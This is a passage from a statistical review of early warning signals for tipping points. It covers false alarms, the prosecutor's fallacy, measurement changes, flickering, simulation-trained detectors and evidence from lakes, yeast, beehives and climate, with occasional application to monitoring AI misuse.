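Trying many settings also makes false positives more likely. With three independent indicators, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%, and choosing among windows and smoothing curves can raise it further. Dakos and colleagues repeated their analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and many degrees of smoothing, and autocorrelation rose under every combination. This is the proper use of such a check, whereas searching the same settings for the strongest trend would increase the risk of a false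 positive.

### Setting a threshold

The last step is to set a threshold for how strong a trend must be to trigger a warning. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases heading for a shift that receive a warning, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of other cases that receive one. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case heading for a shift shows a stronger trend than a randomly chosen case that is not.

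An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher in cases with no transition. Proverbio and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.48 for autocorrelation and 0.32 for variance from daily hive temperatures, so a consistent rise in variance was, if anything, more typical of the colonies that survived. They had only ten hives, so the exact values are uncertain.

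The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor has to use one. Boettiger and Hastings object to setting the threshold by the scientific convention of allowing 5% false positives, because this treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Detectors trained on simulated transitions need a threshold too, because they output a score that someone must turn into a decision.

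How often a warning is right also depends on how common shifts are. Suppose 5% of months precede a shift, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Over 1,000 months, it would correctly flag 35 of the 50 months that precede a shift and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so about 16% of its warnings would be right.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift follows | 35 | 15 | 50 |
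| No shift follows | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 warnings, or about 16%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 3.7%. If shifts followed only 1% of months, about 3% of the original monitor's warnings would be correct.

A warning that is right 16% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated probability of a shift from 5% to 16%. That may justify a low-effort response, such as inspecting recent cases more closely. It would hardly justify shutting down a widely used service, especially as the monitor would raise more than two false alarms in a typical year. Proverbio and colleagues make a similar point about beekeeping, where an imperfect alert a month early could be worth having if it prompts preventive action.

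### The prosecutor's fallacy

The first row of the table gives the probability of a warning when a shift is coming, which is 70%. The first column gives the probability of a shift after a warning, which is 16%. Confusing the two is known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. In the 1968 case *People v. Collins*, a mathematics instructor testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the decision. Even if a random innocent person is very unlikely to match, someone who matches may well be innocent, because a large population may contain several matches.

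Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that research on early warnings is prone to a similar mistake. Researchers often test indicators on historical collapses, such as the end of an ice age or a lake turning murky. These cases can show how often a signal precedes a known collapse, but not how often the same signal appears when no collapse follows.

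Selecting systems because they collapsed also distorts the signals. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if its numbers fall too low, and kept conditions constant so that it was not approaching a threshold. In 266 of 1,000 runs, the population collapsed by chance. They calculated variance, autocorrelation and tau in the usual way for the 500 data points before each collapse. Many of the collapsed populations had much higher tau than otherwise identical populations that survived.

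The excursion that ends in a chance collapse, usually a quick run of losses, raises both indicators without any slowing of recovery.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were not correct, even though these populations did collapse. At the time of the forecast, a collapse was still unlikely because the population was under a strong pull back to its usual size, and most populations that stray that far return. They extended the argument in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), where large chance excursions produced similar patterns whether or not a collapse followed.

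Replication is a better remedy for the bias than cutting the record off before the final run of losses. An early cut would remove the bias in principle, but the analyst doesn't know where that run began, and the cut would also weaken the signal in systems that are approaching a threshold. In a laboratory, researchers can push some populations towards a threshold, leave others alone and compare all of them. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent would be to collect every comparable series, including the many types of fraud that never surged, before looking at any indicator.

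### How the indicators perform at their best

In their paper on the limits to detection, Boettiger and Hastings tested how well variance would work as a warning signal if the standard assumptions were true. They used three records: a simulated population, an experiment in which *Daphnia* (water fleas) declined towards a crash, and Antarctic ice-core data from before a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system drifting steadily towards a fold. They then simulated 500 series from each fitted model and checked whether the trend in variance could be used to distinguish the stable series from the drifting ones.

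They compared this trend with a *likelihood* method, which fits both models to a series and measures how much better the drifting one explains it.

| Record | Data points | Detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Detected by likelihood, at 5% false alarms | False alarms with variance, at 90% detection | False alarms with likelihood, at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
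| *Daphnia* experiment | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the *Daphnia* and ice-core models, the trend in variance was almost useless as a warning. It detected about 5% of approaching transitions with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a warning would barely change the odds of a shift. The likelihood method perfectly separated the ice-core simulations that were approaching a transition from those that were not, so a shortage of data cannot fully explain the poor result. The trend test discards much of the information in a record because it uses only the rank order of variances from overlapping windows.

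The likelihood method had an advantage, however, because the test series came from the same two models that it fits. Real misuse data would probably match neither model. Boettiger and Hastings describe their comparison as a best case for both methods, and they mainly recommend estimating the error rates for one's own data before trusting any indicator. An analyst can do this with a few hundred simulations, and may find that the record is too short for a reliable warning before anyone acts on one.

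Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, examined the speed at which conditions change. They moved a simple model steadily towards a fold and stopped 90% of the way there, so that few runs would tip by chance. For each setting, they generated 5,000 series with a changing control parameter and compared them with series in which the parameter was fixed. The key quantity is ε, the ratio of the system's response time to the time over which conditions change.

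Variance and autocorrelation had predictive skill only when ε was below about 0.1, meaning the system responded at least ten times faster than conditions changed. This limit assumed the best window length for each case, which Clarke and colleagues could identify because they knew which series were approaching the fold. With a poorly chosen window, the limit could drop below 0.01. By their rough estimates, ε is not below 0.1 for any of six large climate systems, and it is between 1 and 4 for the Amazon rainforest.

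If offenders took a month to adjust to a disturbance, the conditions behind a form of AI misuse would have to change over roughly ten months or longer for the indicators to work.

Clarke and colleagues also tested *spatial* indicators, which measure variation between places at one moment and so need no moving window. When the places did not influence each other, the indicators kept some skill up to an ε of about 1, a tenfold improvement. They lost that skill when the places were so closely linked that the whole system moved together. One could compare misuse across countries or platforms in this way, provided that scams do not spread between them too easily.

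In another test, the control parameter moved away from the threshold, so any significant rise in an indicator was a false alarm. The ordinary indicators produced more false alarms than the spatial ones, especially when conditions changed fast. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because Clarke and colleagues made their surrogates from the indicator series, a practice Ben-Yami and colleagues advise against. This problem affects the AUC results less, since they compare moving and fixed conditions at every significance level.

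### When the instrument changes

All of these tests assume that the measurement method stays the same. Suppose a stable system has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, and the instrument adds independent errors with a variance of 1. The recorded variance is then 2, and the recorded autocorrelation is 0.8/2, or 0.4. If a better instrument cuts the error variance to 0.25, the recorded variance falls to 1.25 and the recorded autocorrelation rises to 0.64. Someone who watched only autocorrelation would see a strong warning signal that came entirely from the upgrade.

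*Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series* (Smith, Zotta and colleagues, 2023) studies this effect in satellite records of vegetation. Providers build long records by merging data from several satellites and adjusting them so that their averages and trends match, but their variance and autocorrelation may still differ. Smith and colleagues simulated how five overlapping sensors of different quality would have measured vegetation with constant stability between 1987 and 2017. The changing mix of sensors alone made variance and autocorrelation drift in opposite directions. The simulated curves also resembled the global averages from the real merged record, which suggests that sensor changes affected those averages.

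Smith and colleagues found that calculating the indicators for each place and then averaging them made the bias worse, because real fluctuations differ from place to place and largely cancel out, whereas a new sensor affects every place at once. As long as the sensors were reasonably accurate, averaging the original series before calculating the indicators reduced the bias, and indicators for individual places were fairly reliable. Smith and colleagues recommend using records from a single sensor where they exist.

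They also suggest a rough check, which is to correlate variance with autocorrelation. Slower recovery should raise both, so a negative correlation points to a change in measurement. The check is much less useful if the analyst first converts both indicators into recovery rates. Liu and colleagues proved that the usual variance-based rate already contains the autocorrelation estimate. In a complete record, the gap between the two rates depends mainly on the first data point, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method suits the data.

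Growing data coverage can produce a convincing false signal. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, criticised a 2021 study by Niklas Boers that had found early warning signals in these Atlantic currents. Before 1950, only a few percent of the grid boxes in the salinity data contained a measurement in a given month. The dataset fills empty boxes with the normal seasonal cycle, which has no unusual values, so variance rises as real measurements replace the filler. Chen and Tung found no warning signals in two climate models until they sampled the models only where and when ships and floats had taken measurements.

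Ben-Yami and colleagues, who include Boers, agree that gap-filling can create false signals but dispute that it explains all the observed ones. When they gave their surrogates a similar pattern of gap-filling, the false trends were much smaller than the observed trends in parts of the North Atlantic. For one index based on sea-surface temperature, the trend was significant at the 5% level in 86% of the plausible versions of one dataset and 65% of those of another. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) also accepts the signals as real, but warns against extrapolating them to a date of collapse. The dispute is about how much of the trend data coverage explains, and answering that required detailed records of where every measurement came from.

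Smaller interventions can also affect the indicators. In the hive data, some abrupt changes in variance and autocorrelation coincided with work on the sensors at the end of September. The equivalent in AI monitoring might be replacing the classifier that labels harmful conversations or adding sources to an incident database. If the developer has stored the logs, it can run the new classifier over the old conversations and recalculate the whole series, a remedy that satellite researchers usually lack.

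## Flickering and detectors trained on simulations

The indicators described so far measure how slowly a system recovers within one valley, or stable state. In *flickering*, strong random disturbances push a system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. This can begin long before the original state disappears. Flickering affects variance and autocorrelation in confusing ways, which is one reason researchers have started training neural networks to recognise it.

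### What flickering does to the data

In *Flickering as an early warning signal*, Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer (2013) simulated a lake that turns murky as phosphorus flows in. They raised the inflow from 0.25 to 0.75 over 2,000 time steps. With weak noise, the lake stayed clear until close to the threshold, at an inflow of about 0.66. With noise five times as strong, it began to flicker around step 800, when the inflow was only 0.45.

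Before that point the standard deviation had risen, but autocorrelation and skewness had barely changed. All three then rose steeply. Autocorrelation and skewness therefore responded only once the lake had begun shifting temporarily into the murky state. In a system where each such shift does damage, as a wave of fraud would, these two indicators would rise steeply only when the first harm occurs.

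A simple example shows why the indicators behave this way. Suppose the two states lie 6 units apart, and the system fluctuates within each state with a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.3. If it spends a share p of its time in the upper state, jumps between the states add 36p(1 − p) to the variance. Their effect on autocorrelation depends on how long the system stays in each state compared with the time between measurements.

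| Share of time in upper state | Variance | Skewness | Autocorrelation, long visits | Autocorrelation, very short visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

In the column for long visits, the chances of leaving each state total 10% per measurement. In the last column, the current state gives no information about the state at the next measurement. Flickering can therefore raise or lower autocorrelation, whereas critical slowing down should raise it. Skewness peaks early, while visits are still rare, then falls as variance keeps rising. Dakos and colleagues saw the same sequence in their simulations and suggest that such combinations of trends may be more informative than any single trend.

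A histogram of the values is more direct evidence, because it can show a second peak. Two equally common states of this kind produce two peaks only if they are more than two standard deviations apart, so a missing second peak doesn't rule out flickering. If the noise has a steady size s, the histogram also gives the shape of the landscape: the height V at a point is −(s²/2) times the logarithm of how often the system is there, plus a constant. If values at a peak are 20 times as common as values in the trough beside it, the hill between the states is about 1.5s² high. Critical slowing down doesn't reveal the other state's shape in this way, because the system never enters that state.

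Reconstructing the landscape worked fairly well in the simulated lake, but only once the lake was well inside the range of inflows where both states were stable. It also produced valleys that did not exist, and Dakos and colleagues knew in advance that there were two states to find.

### The evidence from Lake Erhai

The best-known field example is Lake Erhai in south-western China. For *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state* (2012), Wang, Dearing and colleagues studied the remains of diatoms, a group of algae, in the lake's sediment. The mix of species shifted around 2001, and the researchers concluded that it had flickered for 10 to 30 years beforehand. Variance rose while autocorrelation and skewness fell, and the histogram had a weak second peak. The table shows how this pattern could result from frequent short visits to the other state.

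Within a year, Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, argued that the result may reflect the data processing more than the diatoms. Standard indicators need measurements at equal, independent time steps, and sediment rarely provides them. Deeper layers are more compressed, so a slice of the same thickness covers more years. If each slice averaged five independent years at the bottom of a core and one year at the top, variance would rise fivefold from bottom to top even if the lake hadn't changed. Interpolating to equal time steps creates the autocorrelation problems described earlier.

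Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2013) responded in *Wang et al. reply*. Three members of the team returned to the lake in *Identifying and anticipating tipping points in lake ecosystems* (Langdon, Dearing and colleagues, 2016) and reported that the 2001 shift appears with both equal and unequal time steps. This finding supports the shift more than the flickering before it. For the preceding decades they mentioned only increased variance, and they also wrote that researchers cannot yet identify early warning signals in lakes with confidence.

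Whether Erhai has two stable states is also unsettled. Langdon and colleagues say that monitoring data show hysteresis. But in *Early warning of critical transitions in biodiversity from compositional disorder* (2016), Doncaster, Alonso Chávez and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, found too little evidence of hysteresis to identify the type of transition. They used the correlation between the number of species and how unpredictable the species mix is, an indicator that does not need equal time steps. This correlation changed sign up to three decades before the shifts in Erhai and a second lake. Erhai is reasonable evidence that a lake's ecology can change measurably decades before a lasting shift, but weak evidence that flickering was the cause.

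### Other reasons for two peaks

A histogram ignores the order of the data, so two separate populations can produce the same peaks as one flickering system, in which the same unit visits both states. If one gang always attempts small frauds and another always attempts large ones, the pooled amounts have two peaks although neither gang ever changes. Splitting the records by gang would reveal this, because each gang's amounts would have only one peak.

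Mixtures can change over time too. A developer might move users gradually from one version of an AI agent to another that behaves differently. As the new version's share of sessions rises from zero to a half, the variance across sessions rises from 1 to 10, as in the table, and then falls again as the rollout finishes. Anyone who did not separate the versions could mistake this routine update for a sign of an approaching critical transition.

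Changing conditions are harder to exclude. Misuse may jump between two levels because a developer keeps switching a safeguard on and off, so that each level is the response to a different setting. The analyst can check whether the jumps match a log of such changes, and whether both levels ever occur under the same conditions. Jumps caused by noise under fixed conditions come at irregular intervals, with many short stays at a level and a few long ones, whereas regular jumps suggest a cycle.

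Even true flickering doesn't necessarily mean that a threshold is getting closer. Dakos and colleagues also held the inflow of phosphorus constant and increased only the noise, and the lake began to flicker in much the same way. This can mislead because a histogram shows the height of the hill only relative to the noise. If s doubled in the earlier example and the hill stayed the same, values at the peak would be about twice as common as values in the trough, instead of 20 times. Someone who assumed constant noise would conclude that the hill had nearly disappeared.

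Comparing places may help, but only if they are weakly connected. In a spatial version of the model, places flickered locally only when connections were weak, and the overall transition was then gradual. Strongly connected places shifted together.

### Training a detector on simulated transitions

Because there are so many patterns to distinguish, researchers train neural networks to learn them from examples. Real transitions are too rare to provide enough examples, so researchers simulate them. Bury, Sujith and colleagues popularised this approach with *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021). They generated random two-variable equations, slowly pushed many of them towards a threshold with noise added, and trained a network on the data before each transition.

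The network outputs probabilities for four outcomes: a fold; a *Hopf bifurcation*, where a steady state gives way to cycles; a *transcritical bifurcation*, where two equilibria meet and exchange stability, as when a population can no longer sustain itself and extinction becomes the stable state; and no transition. These probabilities give some information about what lies beyond the threshold, which variance and autocorrelation do not. Bury and colleagues found their network more sensitive than the generic indicators, with fewer false positives. It can be trained without data from the system under study because different systems behave alike near the same kind of threshold.

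Other detectors followed. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to separate catastrophic transitions from smoother ones. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to systems that change in steps, such as populations with separate generations. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) presents a detector designed for irregularly spaced data.

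*From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a study of forecasting skill, reports that detectors trained on simulations sometimes give a transition a probability of 1 well before it happens, but are prone to false positives on cases outside their training set. False positives are the main concern for human-made data, because no one has shown that fraud or agent behaviour follows the family of equations used in the training set.

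### A detector for flickering

Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a detector to recognise flickering, using 2,000 simulated series with flickering and 2,000 without. They tested it on six simulated systems with different equations from the training data. In the flickering runs, the control parameter drifted towards a threshold. In the comparison runs, it stayed fixed while the noise grew and then shrank, so variance rose although no transition was approaching. Variance distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUC of about 0.5 in most systems, and the detector did markedly better in all six.

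The comparison runs were designed to make variance misleading, so its poor score is unsurprising. A more serious problem is that, in both training and testing, the control parameter drifted in every flickering series and stayed fixed in all the others. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the drift in a series' level rather than the flickering. Testing it on series that flicker under a fixed control parameter, and on series that drift but have no second state, would settle this.

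On real data, the detector raised its estimate before the transition in three of five records. Two of these were body temperature records from hibernating dormice, and the third was a sediment record of the drying of East Africa several thousand years ago. The detector missed the transitions in the other two records, which were also from dormice and also contained flickering, perhaps because the temperature spikes were spaced differently from those in the training data. All five records included a transition, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

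It is also doubtful that noise caused the jumps in these records. Hibernating animals warm up periodically as part of their normal physiology, and the African droughts recurred about every 160 years, which could indicate a cycle. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also stretched each record to 100,000 points by interpolation. A year of hourly temperatures has at most 8,784 readings, so over 90% of the points in the dormouse record were interpolated.

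### Learning from examples of the same system

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, tried to reduce the dependence on training data. Their model, TipPFN, can use a few earlier records from the same system, with the distance to the threshold marked at each point, to interpret a new record without retraining. This is *in-context learning*, which chatbots also use when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt. TipPFN estimates the remaining distance to the threshold, from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold), with a range of uncertainty.

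Sevinchan and colleagues trained it on about 3.7 million simulated tasks involving fold, Hopf and transcritical bifurcations. They then compared it with other methods on 15 datasets, using only data from before each transition. Some of the AUCs follow.

| Test data | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples | Trend in variance | Bury network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fold, as in training | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
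| Atlantic currents model, threshold crossed | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Atlantic currents model, rate-induced | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Overheating compost model, rate-induced | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Water-flea extinctions | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Average of all 15 datasets | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Most of TipPFN's skill comes from the examples it is given. *From trends to optimized forecasts* attributes its reasonable skill on rate-induced and noise-induced tipping to in-context learning, but in the rate-induced Atlantic model TipPFN was worse than guessing until it had examples. The Bury network did even worse, scoring 0.10, and a monitor relying on it would have shown the lowest risk just before the shift. However, examples made the compost predictions worse.

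TipPFN's average lead is partly due to its receiving several variables, some of which carried traces of the control parameter in the simulations, while the older methods received only one. The Bury network also needs at least 500 points, so Sevinchan and colleagues had to stretch or pad shorter windows for it. However, TipPFN still led on six of eight simulated systems when they gave the older networks inputs of their normal length, and the Bury network still trailed after they retrained it on TipPFN's data.

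Results on real measurements are much more limited. Every method failed on seizures and, in the standard test, on a noisy laboratory system that begins to oscillate. Given no examples, TipPFN signalled instability two minutes before a power failure became apparent and estimated the timing of a bacterial population's collapse to within about a week. These are individual records of known collapses, so the prosecutor's fallacy applies fully to them.

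### What human-made data would require

A detector for AI misuse would first need training data that look like misuse records. Simulations driven by smooth random noise contain no reporting delays, weekly cycles, viral news stories or model releases. The training cases without a transition matter most, and they should include ordinary growth, short-lived spikes, staged rollouts and new classifiers, because a network trained without these may well treat them as signs of a transition. Where there are enough real events, a detector can be trained on those instead, as on r/place, Reddit's shared drawing canvas.

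In-context learning needs earlier episodes from a comparable system, and it is hard to judge in advance which episodes are relevant. TipPFN's scores fell when its examples came from a differently configured version of the same simulated system. Past waves of phone fraud might similarly be a poor guide to deepfake fraud. It is also unknown how far those waves were from a threshold at each point. An analyst would have to estimate the distances from the date of the surge, which assumes that the surge was a critical transition.

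The detectors also need enough data points. TipPFN used windows of up to 128 points, or about four months of daily data, and the Bury network needs at least 500, or about 16 months. With monthly incident counts, 128 points would take more than 10 years to collect and 500 would take more than 41. Daily platform logs are therefore a much more realistic input than public incident databases.

Before anyone acted on the detector's warnings, it would have to be tested on many real series that its developers had never used, most of which did not shift, with its threshold fixed beforehand. The tests of TipPFN compared it with variance, autocorrelation, skewness and other networks, but not with the current level of the series, the simple measure that did slightly better in the beehives. TipPFN's uncertainty range can't be relied on for unfamiliar data because, as Sevinchan and colleagues acknowledge,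 its statistical interpretation holds only for the kinds of system covered in training. A trustworthy detector would need a separate check for data unlike its training set, and should give no estimate when the check finds such data.

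## Results in ecology, climate and medicine

Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied early warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. Dakos and colleagues advise caution about these figures because many of the studies used simple systems or laboratory conditions, most researchers already knew that a shift had happened, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

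Their review gives another reason for caution. Of the 65 indicators it lists, 44 appear in only one paper. The least-used indicators generally had positive results, while variance, autocorrelation and skewness had results of every kind. A tailor-made indicator may suit its system better, but a positive result is also easier to get when someone designs the indicator for one dataset and already knows how the record ends.

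Studies are more informative when the researchers controlled the approach to the threshold or included systems that did not shift. The results generally get worse as that control decreases.

### Yeast and a whole lake

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, pushed replicate populations of baker's yeast towards collapse. Yeast has the kind of feedback that the theory requires. A cell growing on table sugar breaks it down between its membrane and its wall, and most of the product diffuses away to other cells, so cells grow well in a dense population but starve in a sparse one. Every day the researchers diluted each culture by moving a small part of it into fresh medium, and they used the strength of this dilution as the control parameter.

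Researchers mapped the stable states of yeast populations by experiment, so they could test the early warning indicators against a threshold whose position they knew. Because the populations were replicates, those far from the threshold served as controls for those near it. Near the threshold, fluctuations in density became larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts, and the populations became more vulnerable to disturbance. Variation and autocorrelation also rise when a yeast population's environment slowly deteriorates, whether through a rising death rate or a shrinking food supply, although the indicators perform better in some environments than in others.

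This is among the strongest evidence for critical slowing down, but it relates the signals to distance from the threshold and gives no lead time in days. Jeff Gore, whose laboratory did the work, told MIT News that the same mechanism is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild but is very hard to prove there.

Stephen Carpenter's group came closer to natural conditions in an experiment on a whole lake in Wisconsin, published in 2011. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish, which reduced the number of small fish, increased the number of tiny animals that small fish eat, and eventually changed the food web. A neighbouring lake without the added predators served as a reference. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recount that variance and autocorrelation in the treated lake's plankton and water-quality data rose as the lake approached this shift.

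The signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. That lead time is measured to the end of the transition, so part of it may have come after the change began. The study had only one lake of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often such a warning would be wrong.

### Long records from lakes and seas

Experimenters can judge a warning signal after the event, but managers have to act without knowing what will happen to a population, and most have no reference lake for comparison. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* makes this point about two bird species. The study found no warning signals in either species, but the method succeeded only if neither population was about to crash.

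Long records with known outcomes allow better tests of early warning signals. In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) examined 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, averaging 39 years in length. They identified turning points, where the long-term trend changed between rising, falling and flat, and checked whether variance or autocorrelation had given a warning in the ten years before.

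Of the 170 cases counted for variance, only 9% were correct warnings, while 38% were turning points without a warning and 53% were warnings without a turning point. Variance therefore gave a warning before about a fifth of the turning points, and about 15% of its warnings were right. Autocorrelation did slightly better. It gave a warning before 24% of turning points, and 21% of its warnings were right. Only one record contained a correct warning and no errors.

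Burthe and colleagues also compared the real turning points with randomly placed ones. The timing of the warnings was significantly related to the real turning points in 2 of the 35 records with turning points, about as many as expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

These figures don't include a false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because nobody counted the quiet periods in which the indicators correctly gave no warning. The target was also very broad, since a population that stopped growing counted as having reached a turning point even if it had lost no stability. Burthe and colleagues considered the test fair because, as Kéfi and colleagues showed, critical slowing down can also precede smooth transitions. But a population may level off because its food supply did, and the theory predicts no warning in that case. The test shows how the indicators perform on whatever records are available,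 which is how someone monitoring a system without a model of it would use them.

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) were much more selective, choosing five lakes with well-documented, lasting shifts and a known mechanism that could create two stable states, such as competition between underwater plants and algae. They calculated four indicators for each of 16 records, 64 tests in total.

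In 14 of the 16 records, at least one of the four indicators changed in the expected direction before the shift. If the indicators were independent and each had an even chance of changing in that direction, this would happen in about 15 records. Variance and autocorrelation rose together in five records, compared with four expected by chance. Over all 64 tests, 44% of the trends were opposite to the expected direction. Only three trends were distinguishable from those in surrogate data for more than half of the window lengths.

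To estimate lead times, Gsell and colleagues repeatedly cut the last year off each record. Some indicators would have given a warning one year before the shift and others more than ten. But in 17 of the tests, the trend already had the expected sign in the shortest record they tried, which was three years long. Anyone monitoring those indicators would have been on alert from the start, with no information about when the shift would come.

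Gsell and colleagues had no comparable lakes that had stayed stable. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, included stable systems and first checked which shifts looked like critical transitions. They required an abrupt break both over time and in relation to environmental conditions, two peaks in the histogram, and signs of hysteresis. Of the 18 communities they classified (plant and animal plankton in nine lakes), only four met the criteria. In Lake Washington, both plant and animal plankton had shifted abruptly, but only the plant plankton qualified.

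O'Brien and colleagues then tested the indicators on 44 series from communities that went through a critical transition and 242 from communities that did not. For each method, they removed trends and seasons in whichever way worked best on the series with transitions, so the results probably overstate how well the methods perform. The table shows the most balanced single indicator, which is based on the shared pattern with the highest autocorrelation across all of a lake's plankton series. It also shows two versions of EWSNet, Deb and colleagues' neural network, which differ in how the training data are scaled.

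| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-pattern indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Shared-pattern indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

The network detected 92% of the transitions but also raised the alarm for 80% of the stable series. About 15% of the series came from transitions, so a warning from this version would raise the probability of a transition from 15% to only 17%. After a change in scaling, the same network hardly ever raised the alarm.

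The standard procedure, which looks for a trend in a moving window over a single series, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. Indicators that combined several series in a window that grew as data arrived had the best overall result, 71%, also on yearly data. The uncertainty range for that figure was 47% to 87%, so these indicators may be no better than guessing.

### Ten beehives

The honeybee study by Proverbio and colleagues is small, but it has a comparison group, which most field studies lack. In 2018, researchers in northern Italy set up two groups of five hives, 4 km apart. They left one group untreated, so that *Varroa* mites infested it, and kept the other nearly free of mites. Four of the five infested colonies collapsed, and the other six colonies survived. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

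Bees keep a healthy hive close to 35 °C in summer, so unstable or falling temperatures might indicate a weakening colony. Proverbio and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
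| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The plain mean came out ahead in both datasets. Daily minimum temperature, which earlier research had suggested as a promising indicator, scored 0.48.

The mean might do better for a theoretical reason. In all three bee colony models that Proverbio and colleagues analysed, the colony shrinks steadily to nothing as foraging bees die faster. This is a transcritical bifurcation, so the transition can be anticipated from the level of the series, which is usually not possible before a fold. When a system visibly declines first, the specialised indicators may add nothing to a plot of the data.

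However, the ranking is uncertain because the study had only ten hives. By the standard formula, an indicator with no skill would typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 in a sample of this size. All six values in the table lie within that range, so the study can't establish that the mean is better than variance, or even better than guessing. It shows only that a very strong signal in any of them is unlikely. All the infested hives were also at one site and all the treated hives at another, so differences between the sites could have affected the scores.

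Even the best indicator would have helped little. Proverbio and colleagues chose the best threshold for the mean in hindsight and recorded when each hive first stayed past it for at least five days. On daily data, the alarm went off in two of the four hives that collapsed and in all six that survived. The earliest alarm came from a healthy hive, on 11 September. On the 20-minute data, every hive eventually set off the alarm. Hives cool down in autumn whether or not they are dying. Some alarms came weeks before an abrupt change in temperature, but lead times can't be calculated because nobody knows exactly when the colonies died.

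Temperature was also a poor substitute for colony size. In several hives it stayed stable while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the number held steady or grew. Counting the bees directly requires a trained observer at sunset, and in this study they were counted about once a month. The health of individual bees might show clearer warning signs, because the feedbacks that affect it could support two stable states, but any reliable way of measuring it kills the bee.

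Even with better sensors, collecting enough data would take too long. The indicators needed about 1,600 days of it in the simulated colonies, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

### Climate

Climate scientists can't set up a second Earth as a control, so they rely heavily on models to interpret the signals. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) used a simple model of the Atlantic currents. In the model, the currents carry salt north, which keeps them flowing, and fresh water weakens them. If this feedback is strong, a gradual increase in fresh water makes the currents shift abruptly. If it is weak, they change smoothly and reversibly. Variance, autocorrelation and a third measure of recovery all rose significantly in both versions, so a significant rise alone doesn't show that an abrupt shift is coming.

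The signals therefore can't show which kind of change is coming, just as they couldn't in the grazed vegetation that Kéfi and colleagues modelled. Predicting the kind of change requires separate evidence about the strength of the feedback.

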